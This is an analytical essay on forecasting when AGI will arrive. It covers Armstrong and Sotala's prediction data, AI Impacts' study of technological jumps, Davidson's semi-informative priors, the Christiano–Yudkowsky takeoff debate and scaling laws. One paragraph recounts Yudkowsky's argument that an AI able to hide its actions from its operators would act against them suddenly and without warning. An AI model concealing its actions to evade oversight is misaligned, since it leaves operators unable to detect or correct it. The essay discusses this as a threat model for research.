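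The data did not support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of 55 forecasters whose life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala also had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts develop good judgement when they make similar decisions many times and soon learn whether they were right. Someone predicting AGI has never seen one built and may wait decades for the answer. The task is hardest if AGI needs a new insight. Managers can estimate how long a project will take when it mainly needs a lot of work, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture.

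Forecasters seem to do better with short periods and exact measures. The median forecast of AI scores for 2025 on five tests related to AI research was mostly accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Those forecasters could look at recent scores on the same tests, which Simon and Good could not do for AGI.

### A mistake about the experts

The finding about experts was a mistake. Armstrong had published the data, and in *AI timeline prediction data* he encouraged readers to estimate the dates themselves. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column called "expert authority", which recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction. That label covered experts who relied on intuition and outsiders who relied on experts. Experts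 who gave an argument or a model fell into the non-expert group, so Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison.

Both men accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argued that their other evidence against expert forecasts still stood, since experts disagreed widely and many of their predictions had failed. Armstrong then compared the forecasters by field:

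| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, although they are small. The preference for dates about twenty years away is also weaker than it first seemed. In the original analysis, 36 percent of the dates fell in a ten-year window, and in this one the same share fell in a fifteen-year window.

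The database also contained duplicates, survey results, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and statements that were not about general AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes these and adds a few missing entries, reducing the total from 95 to 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030, and the mean moved from 2040 to 2046. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date by which human-level AI was thought more likely than not was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

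These 65 predictions are still a narrow sample. Muehlhauser found that 46 of them came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a prediction also tend to give earlier dates. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey dates were 7 to 23 years later in three of seven cases and similar in the rest.

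### What the failed forecasts show

Fifteen of the original 95 predictions had failed by 2012, and Armstrong and Sotala thought it a bad sign that the failed predictions looked so much like the rest. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this comparison misleads. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year groups have failed, along with two of the twenty-year groups and one of the thirty-year groups. Half the failed predictions are ten-year ones, although these were only a third of the total. Short predictions fail first, so the failed predictions should not look like the whole set. If they do, recent forecasters have probably been choosing different time spans from earlier ones.

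Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years ahead. The six made before 1980 were more optimistic, since all of them fell below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6 percent of the time (0.5⁶).

People in different decades who keep predicting AGI in "about twenty or thirty years" may be ignoring what has happened in the meantime, but the repeated forecast does not prove this. If AGI had a constant yearly chance of arriving, as mathematical proofs seem to have, the expected wait would stay the same each year until it arrived.

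Until AGI exists, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed, even in the year before AGI arrives. The past failures are therefore also weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon than they seem. They do show that a researcher's confidence is poor evidence that AGI is near, because confident people in several past decades predicted early dates and no AGI followed.

### Technologies that jumped

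AI Impacts began its study of sudden technological progress in 2015 and last revised it substantially in 2020. It looked for inventions known for sudden success, such as the cotton gin, and asked others for suggestions. Discover reported that the researchers offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. For each invention, they chose a measure, such as the weight of cotton a person could clean in a day, and calculated how many years of earlier progress each new record equaled.

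They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Robust jumps are those that plainly depart from a clear trend.

| Size of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, because some events broke records in more than one trend. They range from an Egyptian pyramid built around 2650 BC to a superconductor discovered in 1987. They also include two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, and a German gun of 1918 that fired shells higher than any man-made object had gone before. Earlier, when it had verified only around five jumps of more than about ten years, AI Impacts called such jumps rare.

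Many famous inventions did not produce a jump. Penicillin caused no jump of ten years or more in deaths from syphilis in the United States. AlexNet, the neural network whose success in a 2012 image-recognition contest helped start the deep learning boom, caused no such jump in error rates either. The AlexNet result is weak because the earlier trend covered only two years.

### Nuclear weapons and the *Great Eastern*

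Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives improved from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. This is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Kilogram for kilogram, the nuclear weapons of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old rate, the improvement would have taken:

log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) × 500 years ≈ 5,600 years

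AI Impacts used its own data to estimate the jump at about 7,000 years. Fitting a straight line to the same two early figures would give about three million years. The estimate depends heavily on the curve chosen, but the jump is large with any sensible curve.

The atomic bomb made explosives far more powerful in a single day, but it took years to develop. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945 after a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Scientists on the project had years of warning, but most other people had none because the work was secret.

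The *Great Eastern* is a much weaker case. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no complete record of the largest ships, so it used warships of the Royal Navy to estimate the trend. If a fivefold increase is worth 400 years, as the exponential curve implies, ships had been growing by only about 0.4 percent a year:

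ln(5) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.004

The warships had been growing faster and faster, which is why the hyperbolic curve puts the ship only 11 to 13 years ahead. That curve described the past better than the exponential curve, but it would still have been useless for predicting the following decade because it predicted ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s.

The ship also ran at a loss, and its owners never filled its holds. Nobody built a larger one for about forty years. Brunel had shown that a very large ship was possible before there was much use for one.

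### Which measures jump

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are a loose upper limit for similar technologies in general. However, the researchers covered only part of the history of several trends, so they may have missed some jumps. Old data can also create false jumps. Cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, but perhaps only because nobody recorded the machines before them.

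The frequency of jumps depended strongly on what was measured. Sixteen of the trends concerned product features that are desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these contained 73 of the 88 jumps. Another six measured how well a product did its main job, and these contained two jumps, neither of them large. A test score can resemble a ship's size if developers can raise it without making an AI system much more useful. This history therefore gives more reason to expect jumps in single test scores than in the amount of useful work AI can do.

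Some jumps happened because a technology had to reach a threshold before it counted. Early aeroplanes got faster every year, but they didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when their range became long enough. By then they were much faster than ships, and the record jumped by 351 years. The first intercontinental missile brought a similar jump of about 500 years in 1957. Someone who looked only at Atlantic crossings would have had no warning, but anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump, because a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must be extremely fast to travel that far.

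Progress can also speed up after a jump. After the superconductor of 1987, the highest temperature at which a material superconducted rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Progress did not speed up after the *Great Eastern*. A jump to AGI would therefore not guarantee faster progress afterwards, though these cases give some reason to expect it.

On average, each trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, or 0.1 percent a year. These jumps were so big that they still accounted for an average of 14 percent of all the progress in a trend. AGI could also arrive through ordinary progress, without any such jump, so estimating the chance of AGI in a given year requires a different calculation.

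### A yearly chance of AGI

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, presents a method for forecasting when AGI will arrive, using only how long people have been trying to build it and the fact that they have not succeeded. The report defines AGI as software that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

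The method starts from a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If n attempts at something have all failed, the rule gives the next attempt a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of success. This is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Davidson counted each year since 1956, when AI became a research field, as one attempt.

Laplace's rule is far too optimistic for a hard project. In 1956 it would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. Its answer also depends on the trivial choice of what counts as an attempt. Counting each month instead of each year raises the chance of success within ten years to 99 percent.

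Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the chance for the first year, p:

chance next year = 1 ÷ (1/p + n)

If p is 1/300, this amounts to imagining one success and 299 failures before the start. After 50 real failures, at the end of 2006, the chance for the next year was 1 in 350. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the chance for 2027 is 1 in 370.

For a period of k years, the yearly chances combine into another short formula:

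chance within k years = k ÷ (1/p + n + k − 1)

With p = 1/300, 64 failures by the end of 2020 and a period of 16 years, this gives 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2 percent, the figure Davidson reports for AGI by 2036. The last column of the table also matches his results for the other values.

| Chance in the first year | Chance for 2007 | Chance for 2027 | Chance for 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.9% | 1.4% | 20% |
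| 1/100 | 0.67% | 0.59% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.29% | 0.27% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.095% | 0.093% | 1.5% |

The choice of p affects the result much more than the years of failure do. A few decades without AGI are no surprise to someone who already thought it would probably take centuries. With p = 1/300, the method doesn't give a 50 percent chance of AGI until 2255. Davidson also assumed that the imaginary record contained exactly one success. With half a success and the same p, real failures count twice as much, and the chance for 2027 falls to 0.23 percent.

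He chose p by comparing AGI with several kinds of past achievements. For 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientists had pursued, the median time to success was 75 years. His optimistic estimate from this group was 1/50, and his cautious one was 1/300 because the list leaves out failures. Technologies that transform work and society are rare, so he set an upper limit of 1/130 from that comparison. He got about 1/170 from mathematical conjectures, which he considered the least relevant. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 and called all these arguments fairly weak.

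A forecaster with specific evidence can use the result as a starting point. For the ten years from 2007, p = 1/300 gives a 2.8 percent chance of AGI, or odds of about 35 to 1 against. To make a forecast like Peter Voss's as likely as not, the evidence would have to be about 35 times as probable if AGI was coming within ten years as if it was not. The confidence of a company's staff is much weaker evidence than that, because people have so often been confident when no AGI was coming. To make AGI in 2027 alone as likely as not, the evidence would have to be 369 times as probable if AGI was coming that year as if it was not.

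### Counting compute instead of years

Years may be the wrong thing to count if progress depends mostly on the resources developers use. Davidson also tried counting each 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system as an attempt. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that this assumes compute is a major cause of AI progress. A third version counts each 1 percent increase in the combined years researchers have worked on AI.

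Davidson used percentages because he did not know even roughly how much effort AGI would need. The number of attempts in a year depends on how quickly compute grows:

attempts = ln(new amount ÷ old amount) ÷ ln(1.01)

A year contains about 34 attempts if the largest amount rises by 40 percent, and about 139 if it rises fourfold. A period of rapid growth can therefore bring as many attempts as several slower decades, which makes AGI in the near future more likely than it would seem from counting years alone.

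| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more years of research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute than the previous largest amount | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central estimate for compute averages about 1 percent a year from 2021 to 2036. Part of the increase comes from a different starting date. In this version, Davidson gave half the weight to the view that serious attempts began only around 2000, when enough computing power to match a human brain first became affordable. On that view, there have been fewer real failures.

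He combined the three versions, set aside a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and adjusted all the weights for the failures so far. This gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. With other inputs he found plausible, the chance by 2036 ranged from 1 to 18 percent.

### What the method leaves out

The method ignores how capable AI systems have become. When it counts by years, it gives a slightly lower chance of AGI for 2027 than for 2007, even though language models can do much that no program could in 2007. Davidson deliberately left this evidence out because he wanted a starting point for people who disagree about how far AI has come. He thought the chances it gave for the next few years were too high, since the best systems of the time were not nearly as capable as AGI. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks AI is now close to AGI would raise the chances.

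The method also takes little account of how AGI is defined, although the definition can move a forecast by decades. The comparisons behind p are so rough that a somewhat easier or harder definition would hardly change them.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a discussion-site copy of Epoch AI's explanation, called the method useless because a "first trial" at AGI has no clear meaning or sensible probability. Nobody in 1957 had even a small chance of building AGI with that year's computers. Davidson agrees that real research is not a series of identical attempts, but replies that the formula can be treated as just a way to spread probability over the total time AGI might take, and that his results depend mainly on the inputs he chose.

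To test this, he tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success is very low in the early years, rises to a peak and slowly declines. He compared one of them with his own model, and after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other. He had assumed nothing about how many steps researchers had already completed, so the model had to allow for the possibility that only one was left.

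## Whether almost-human AI must come first: Christiano and Yudkowsky since 2018

Large jumps have been rare in past technologies, but AGI might be an exception. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (February 2018), Katja Grace of AI Impacts collected reasons for thinking so. She wrote that she did not find any of them very compelling yet, but that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her.

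Paul Christiano had the same idea at the same time, and his essay "Takeoff speeds" became the best-known argument that AGI will arrive gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to it in an online chat in September 2021. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky quotes the essay's main claims and answers them, and the two then argue about what each view predicts.

### The slightly worse version

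Christiano argues that many people are trying to build useful AI, and that a slightly worse version of a product is usually easier to make, so somebody makes it first. He expects a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI to bring almost as much economic growth and military power. Weaker systems should therefore have changed the world before anyone builds the extremely capable one.

He also makes the argument in terms of money. Suppose a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could probably have raised half as much and trained an AI that would merely transform it. Christiano thinks somebody would have done so, because it would have brought six months of enormous profits.

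The argument works only if the weaker system is nearly as useful as the stronger one and somebody notices the opportunity in time, but Yudkowsky disputes both conditions.

Christiano calls his view "slow takeoff", although it is mostly about the period before AGI and he expects the change to take only a few years. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though it has no sudden steps.

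Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only relative to the date of superintelligence. People who expect gradual progress usually expect superintelligence later than he does, so, counting from 2021, they also expect the large effects later.

### Doubling the world's output

To make the disagreement testable, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. The yearly growth rate for any doubling time is:

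growth rate = 2^(1 ÷ years) − 1

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3%, about the present rate |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |

The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise every one-year doubling would pass, since it always lies inside some four-year period.

A takeoff can pass this test and still be very fast. Suppose annual growth starts at 3 percent and the rate doubles every year, to 6, 12, 24, 48 and then 96 percent. Output more than doubles over the first four years of rising growth (1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48 ≈ 2.2), before the first one-year doubling begins. This counts as a slow takeoff, although growth rises from 3 to 96 percent in five years.

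AI Impacts looked for past cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One likely case is the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, though records from that time are sparse. Output had probably not doubled in the preceding 24,000 years. The centuries after 1300 come close, but they differ because output had fallen beforehand. The pattern Christiano expects has therefore probably failed at least once.

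Christiano described the opposing view as economic growth jumping from 3 percent to 3,000 percent a year without a period at 30 percent. Yudkowsky said this was not his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5 percent until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so economists would never record any rapid growth. The test could therefore clearly support Christiano, but nobody would survive to confirm that Yudkowsky was right.

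### The arguments for a jump

Both sides discuss the argument from human evolution more than any other. Yudkowsky had already used it against Hanson in 2008. Christiano replies that AI developers, unlike evolution, will select for usefulness at every stage. The argument is still evidence that a small change can bring many abilities at once. But a sudden arrival depends on well-funded developers overlooking such a change for years, and the argument does not show that they would.

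A related argument is that intelligence may depend on a single algorithm, whose discovery would bring a great advance. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps have still been rare. The group would find the argument compelling if intelligence were unusually simple for an invention, and if very simple inventions caused jumps more often than its research suggests.

Christiano thought that past AI applications had depended relatively little on single key insights. Yudkowsky named the transformer as one such insight, and also AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which did far better than specialists expected. But by his own account, AlphaFold 2 combined many existing pieces that only DeepMind was able to put together. This is better evidence that one skilled team can get ahead than that a single algorithm is missing. The single-algorithm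 argument could still be right, but it has little direct support.

Other arguments depend on thresholds. In one, an AI that became slightly better than people might replace them everywhere at once. AI Impacts answers that people differ in skill and that a machine's advantage varies from task to task, so replacement would happen gradually.

A subtler version of the argument starts from the fact that machines are better at some things than others. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough in every respect to drive alone, it may be far better than people at noticing cyclists, so cyclists' safety would jump when such cars became common. Usually people can use a machine's strengths before it is ready to work alone, as drivers do with computer navigation. But AI Impacts acknowledges that this doesn't always work. If a computer reacts quickly but steers badly, nobody can combine its quick reactions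 with a person's steering.

This threshold argument still holds for work that people cannot divide up. Yudkowsky made a similar point about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a transcript of later conversations that included the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He compared the model to a car that can drive itself in 99 percent of road situations, which is worth almost nothing without a human driver. Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was still "really dumb". He expected its successors to become more useful as they became more intelligent, even before they could handle every case.

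Yudkowsky also described a threshold in an AI's ability to hide its actions. An AI that wanted to act against its operators but could hide only 95 percent of what it did would have good reason to do nothing, because the operators would catch it. A slightly better AI that could hide everything would have no such reason to wait. A small improvement in ability would then cause a sudden change in behaviour, and the earlier system would have given no warning. None of the economic replies apply to this case, although it assumes an AI that already has such aims.

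Christiano expected general ability to appear early and in a weak form. He argued that if generality is very useful, developers will accept a slow and expensive system to get it. Yudkowsky found this plausible as a claim about the technology. He did not think it showed that years would pass before the next stage, because an exciting result might lead a company to give the same system a hundred times as much computing power.

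### A late surge of resources

Finding and training a good AI design takes far more computing power than running the finished system, so whoever first built AGI might be able to run a vast number of copies at once. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of nearly all software. A company that releases a better audio player can put copies on millions of computers, but those computers already have a slightly worse player. Copying can make an existing jump larger but cannot create one, so this argument is not enough on its own.

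A sudden rise in spending is a more serious possibility. Christiano expected people to see AGI coming and invest heavily beforehand. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion a year on hardware research, and he imagined spending in the trillions by the time AI could do AI research. In that scenario, there would be too many competitors for anyone to get far ahead simply by spending more.

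He accepted that this depends on how quickly spending grows. If total spending on AI research went from $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's. The argument from a late surge therefore still holds if investors hold back and then all change their minds at once.

### How far ahead Go was

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and Yudkowsky often cited it as a break in the trend. Christiano tried to measure the break during the conversations. By his estimates, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. The self-taught successor to AlphaGo was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress in about five:

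3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 = 11 years ahead of the trend

Christiano then made deductions because faster hardware accounted for at least two of the years and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the difference in strength. According to Christiano and colleagues, he started the day with an estimate of five or six years, moved to seven to nine, and settled on about ten as his best guess.

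AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it amounts to at least ten years of progress. In 2018, the group had not investigated Go. It wrote that it would consider jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. By Christiano's estimate, Go roughly meets that condition, so the argument from Go is somewhat stronger than Grace's list suggested.

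He explained DeepMind's jump by pointing out that earlier Go programs were mostly the work of individuals or small groups, while DeepMind put a large team and far more computing power into the problem. Jumps are easiest where few people have tried, and he thought AI that mattered to the whole economy would attract too much investment for anyone to make a similar one.

### What investors and researchers miss

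Yudkowsky's main reply was that a field can be crowded even when almost no one is working on the part that matters. Governments and companies spent a great deal on transport around 1900, but very little of that money went to the Wright brothers. Before the first nuclear reactor, most military research was on other things. Similarly, the world might spend a trillion dollars on what people call AI research, and the first AGI might still come from an unusual prototype that hardly anyone had funded.

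Yudkowsky borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, something people could find out but few know. He argued that Christiano's picture requires there to be no secret about the route to AGI. Many rich organisations would have to know which methods will work and how profitable they will be, and act on this as soon as possible. Yudkowsky thought this might happen, as it has in chip manufacturing, but saw no reason to assume it.

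He gave examples of markets reacting late. In September 2021 share prices fell over the debts of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, several weeks after he first read about its problems. He thought investors had also been slow to react to Covid and to the risky mortgages behind the financial crisis of 2008. He saw little reason to expect well-timed investment in AI if markets with so many participants could be late.

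The Evergrande example is weak. The market had drifted down 2.5 percent over two weeks and then fell another 1.5 percent, and Yudkowsky agreed that a fall of about 2 percent was close to noise. Christiano's argument can also hold if investors are a few weeks or months late, but it fails if they miss the right method for several years.

Christiano replied that inventions usually have little effect while few people are working on them. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then many companies were improving it. He expected AI to develop like computers, cars, trains, solar panels and most other technologies. He considered nuclear weapons the most extreme plausible comparison, and even they took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop.

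Yudkowsky denied that having most of the ingredients brings a proportionate part of the effect. He knew of no earlier cryptocurrency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. These examples show that Christiano's first step, that a slightly worse design has a slightly smaller effect, does not always hold. But they are a selection of famous successes, so they don't show how often it fails.

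One of Christiano's forecasts suggests that he trusted competition too much. He expected rivals to reduce Nvidia's large profit margin on AI chips, and Nvidia to do worse than other companies involved in AI. Its profits and market value instead rose enormously as spending on AI grew. This shows that one company can stay ahead for years even when everybody knows how much money is at stake. But a lasting commercial lead is not a jump in what AI can do, and Yudkowsky had made no opposing forecast.

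Christiano also expected Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming assistant, to be earning somewhat under $10 million a year fairly quickly, and then to double its income every year. Coding assistants earned far more than this within a few years. Yudkowsky had said he would not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or spread to most programmers in two, so the result is only weak evidence for his view.

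### What output leaves out

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether AI short of AGI could raise world output much. Yudkowsky thought regulation would prevent it. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but companies needed far longer to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He thought better self-driving cars and cheaper ways to build houses would meet similar obstacles.

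Cotra and Christiano pointed to industries with fewer such obstacles, including chip manufacturing, solar panels, mining equipment and shipping. Christiano expected hardware and software to make up 10 to 20 percent of world output by the time AI systems took over most AI research. Yudkowsky partly agreed, saying that a rise in output of only 10 percent, if it came from a quadrupling of computer production, would be much more relevant to rapid AI progress than general growth. He also said that 10 percent growth in a year, clearly caused by AI, would look like the beginning of the future Christiano expected.

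Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks economic output is the wrong measure, whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right about regulation. He argues that the most important point is when people can no longer prevent a bad outcome from AI. That could happen well before or well after growth speeds up, though he thinks it will probably happen before.

For example, an AI might become able to do all the research in one laboratory while nearly every other business carried on as usual. Statisticians would see no unusual growth, even if the laboratory's systems had improved steadily for years. Or simpler machines might speed up mining and manufacturing long before anyone built AGI. New technology can also lower measured output at first, because companies spend time and money reorganising before they benefit.

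This objection weakens Christiano's test more than his argument. If AGI arrives without a four-year doubling of output, weaker systems may still have come first but had little effect on output. Judging whether abilities jumped therefore requires measuring abilities rather than output. Output is still useful for testing another of his claims, that the world will look very different before AGI exists.

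*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that people who expect AGI to arrive gradually should prepare to influence governments and companies, while those who expect it to arrive suddenly should concentrate on solving the technical problems beforehand, because the first team to build it would have most of the control.

### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed events had refuted other people's views but would not say in advance what he himself expected. Yudkowsky replied that they would both predict the near future by extending present trends, and that they differed mainly about the end. They looked for disagreements that could be settled sooner and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six difficult problems for school pupils.

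*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records forecasts that Christiano and Yudkowsky made in November 2021. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests, and set out a rule for deciding which problem that was. Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

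The deadline caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, Christiano said he hoped to settle the matter based on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold.

In July 2025 two companies announced results at that level:

| Company | Who graded the answers | Result |
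|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The Olympiad's official graders | 35 of 42 points, gold standard |
| OpenAI | Former medallists recruited by the company | 35 of 42 points, gold standard |

OpenAI reported its own result. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's officially graded result is enough to settle the forecast without relying on OpenAI's. Christiano confirmed that the predicted event had happened.

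Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule, so their results did not count against his 4 percent forecast as they did against his 8 percent forecast.

The usual way to score such forecasts is to compare the probabilities that each person gave to what happened. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability Christiano did:

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

If an AI winning gold were the only evidence, somebody who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, they would have given Christiano about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky (0.92 ÷ 0.84). One reader thought a twofold change was far too large, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that changing the weights very little would be reasonable.

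Both men had also considered gold unlikely. One trader reported betting the prediction market's estimate down from 58 percent to 40 percent, which was still far above either man's forecast. Christiano acknowledged that most people working on deep learning would probably agree with Yudkowsky's estimate or give a higher one. The result is therefore better evidence that both men underestimated AI in mathematics than that one of their theories is right.

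Christiano had said beforehand how much a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of AI powerful enough to transform the world by 2040 would rise from 25 to about 40 percent, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to about 50 percent. He also listed reasons why a medal would be weak evidence about whether progress is gradual. Few people had invested in programs that prove theorems, there was almost no earlier trend to extend, and such programs had little economic value. His theory predicts steady progress where many people compete for large profits, and mathematics contests were not such a field in 2021.

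In July 2024, a year before the gold medal, Google DeepMind had announced a result at the silver-medal standard. Christiano had guessed that bronze or silver was considerably more likely than gold and had said that neither would change his views. The progression from silver to gold fits his general argument, but Yudkowsky also expected AI systems to have predecessors. They disagreed about whether AGI's last predecessor would already have transformed the world, which a school mathematics contest could not test.

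## Jumps and steady trends in language models, 2020 to 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky took most of their evidence from other technologies and a few early AI systems. Language models now provide better evidence, because since 2020 several companies have each built a series of them by broadly similar methods, usually with more compute each time. Some measures of these models have improved smoothly for years, while scores on particular tests have risen from almost zero to almost perfect in little more than a year.

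### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure its errors with a quantity called the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is:

loss = −ln(p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 5 percent would have a loss of about 3, and at 37 percent the loss would be about 1.

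In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the parameters, the training text or the compute. When they split the compute optimally between model size and data, the loss was proportional to compute^(−0.05).

| Increase in compute | Loss compared with before |
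|---|---|
| 2 times | 97% |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% |

The pattern held over a more than millionfold range, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. One short, wide network came within 3 percent of the loss of a much deeper, narrower one. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this diminishing returns, since each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent.

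Nobody has proved that the curve must continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the curve as a local description, because its slope can differ between ranges. It also adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues also expected a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. They calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the trend would have to change by then.

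Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide large changes in what a model can do. They compared this to economic growth, which can be steady while the technologies behind it change completely.

### The report of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such changes. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a typical graph, models do no better than guessing until compute reaches some level, and then their scores rise steeply.

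| Ability | Models | Compute at which it appeared (arithmetic operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Results on the Word in Context benchmark show how easily researchers can misjudge what a language model lacks. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example, and its developers suggested that the design or the training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute and no major change of design.

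Wei and colleagues noted that better training data or methods can lower these levels. For example, one technique for teaching models to follow written instructions at first seemed to need a model with 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon made it work in smaller models of a different design.

The graphs also had few points. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, and the models that succeeded had used 30 to 50 times as many. A gradual rise between those amounts would have looked like a jump.

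### The arithmetic of the reply

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has several steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. If the steps are independent:

chance that the whole answer is right = (chance that one step is right)^(number of steps)

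| Chance that each step is right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

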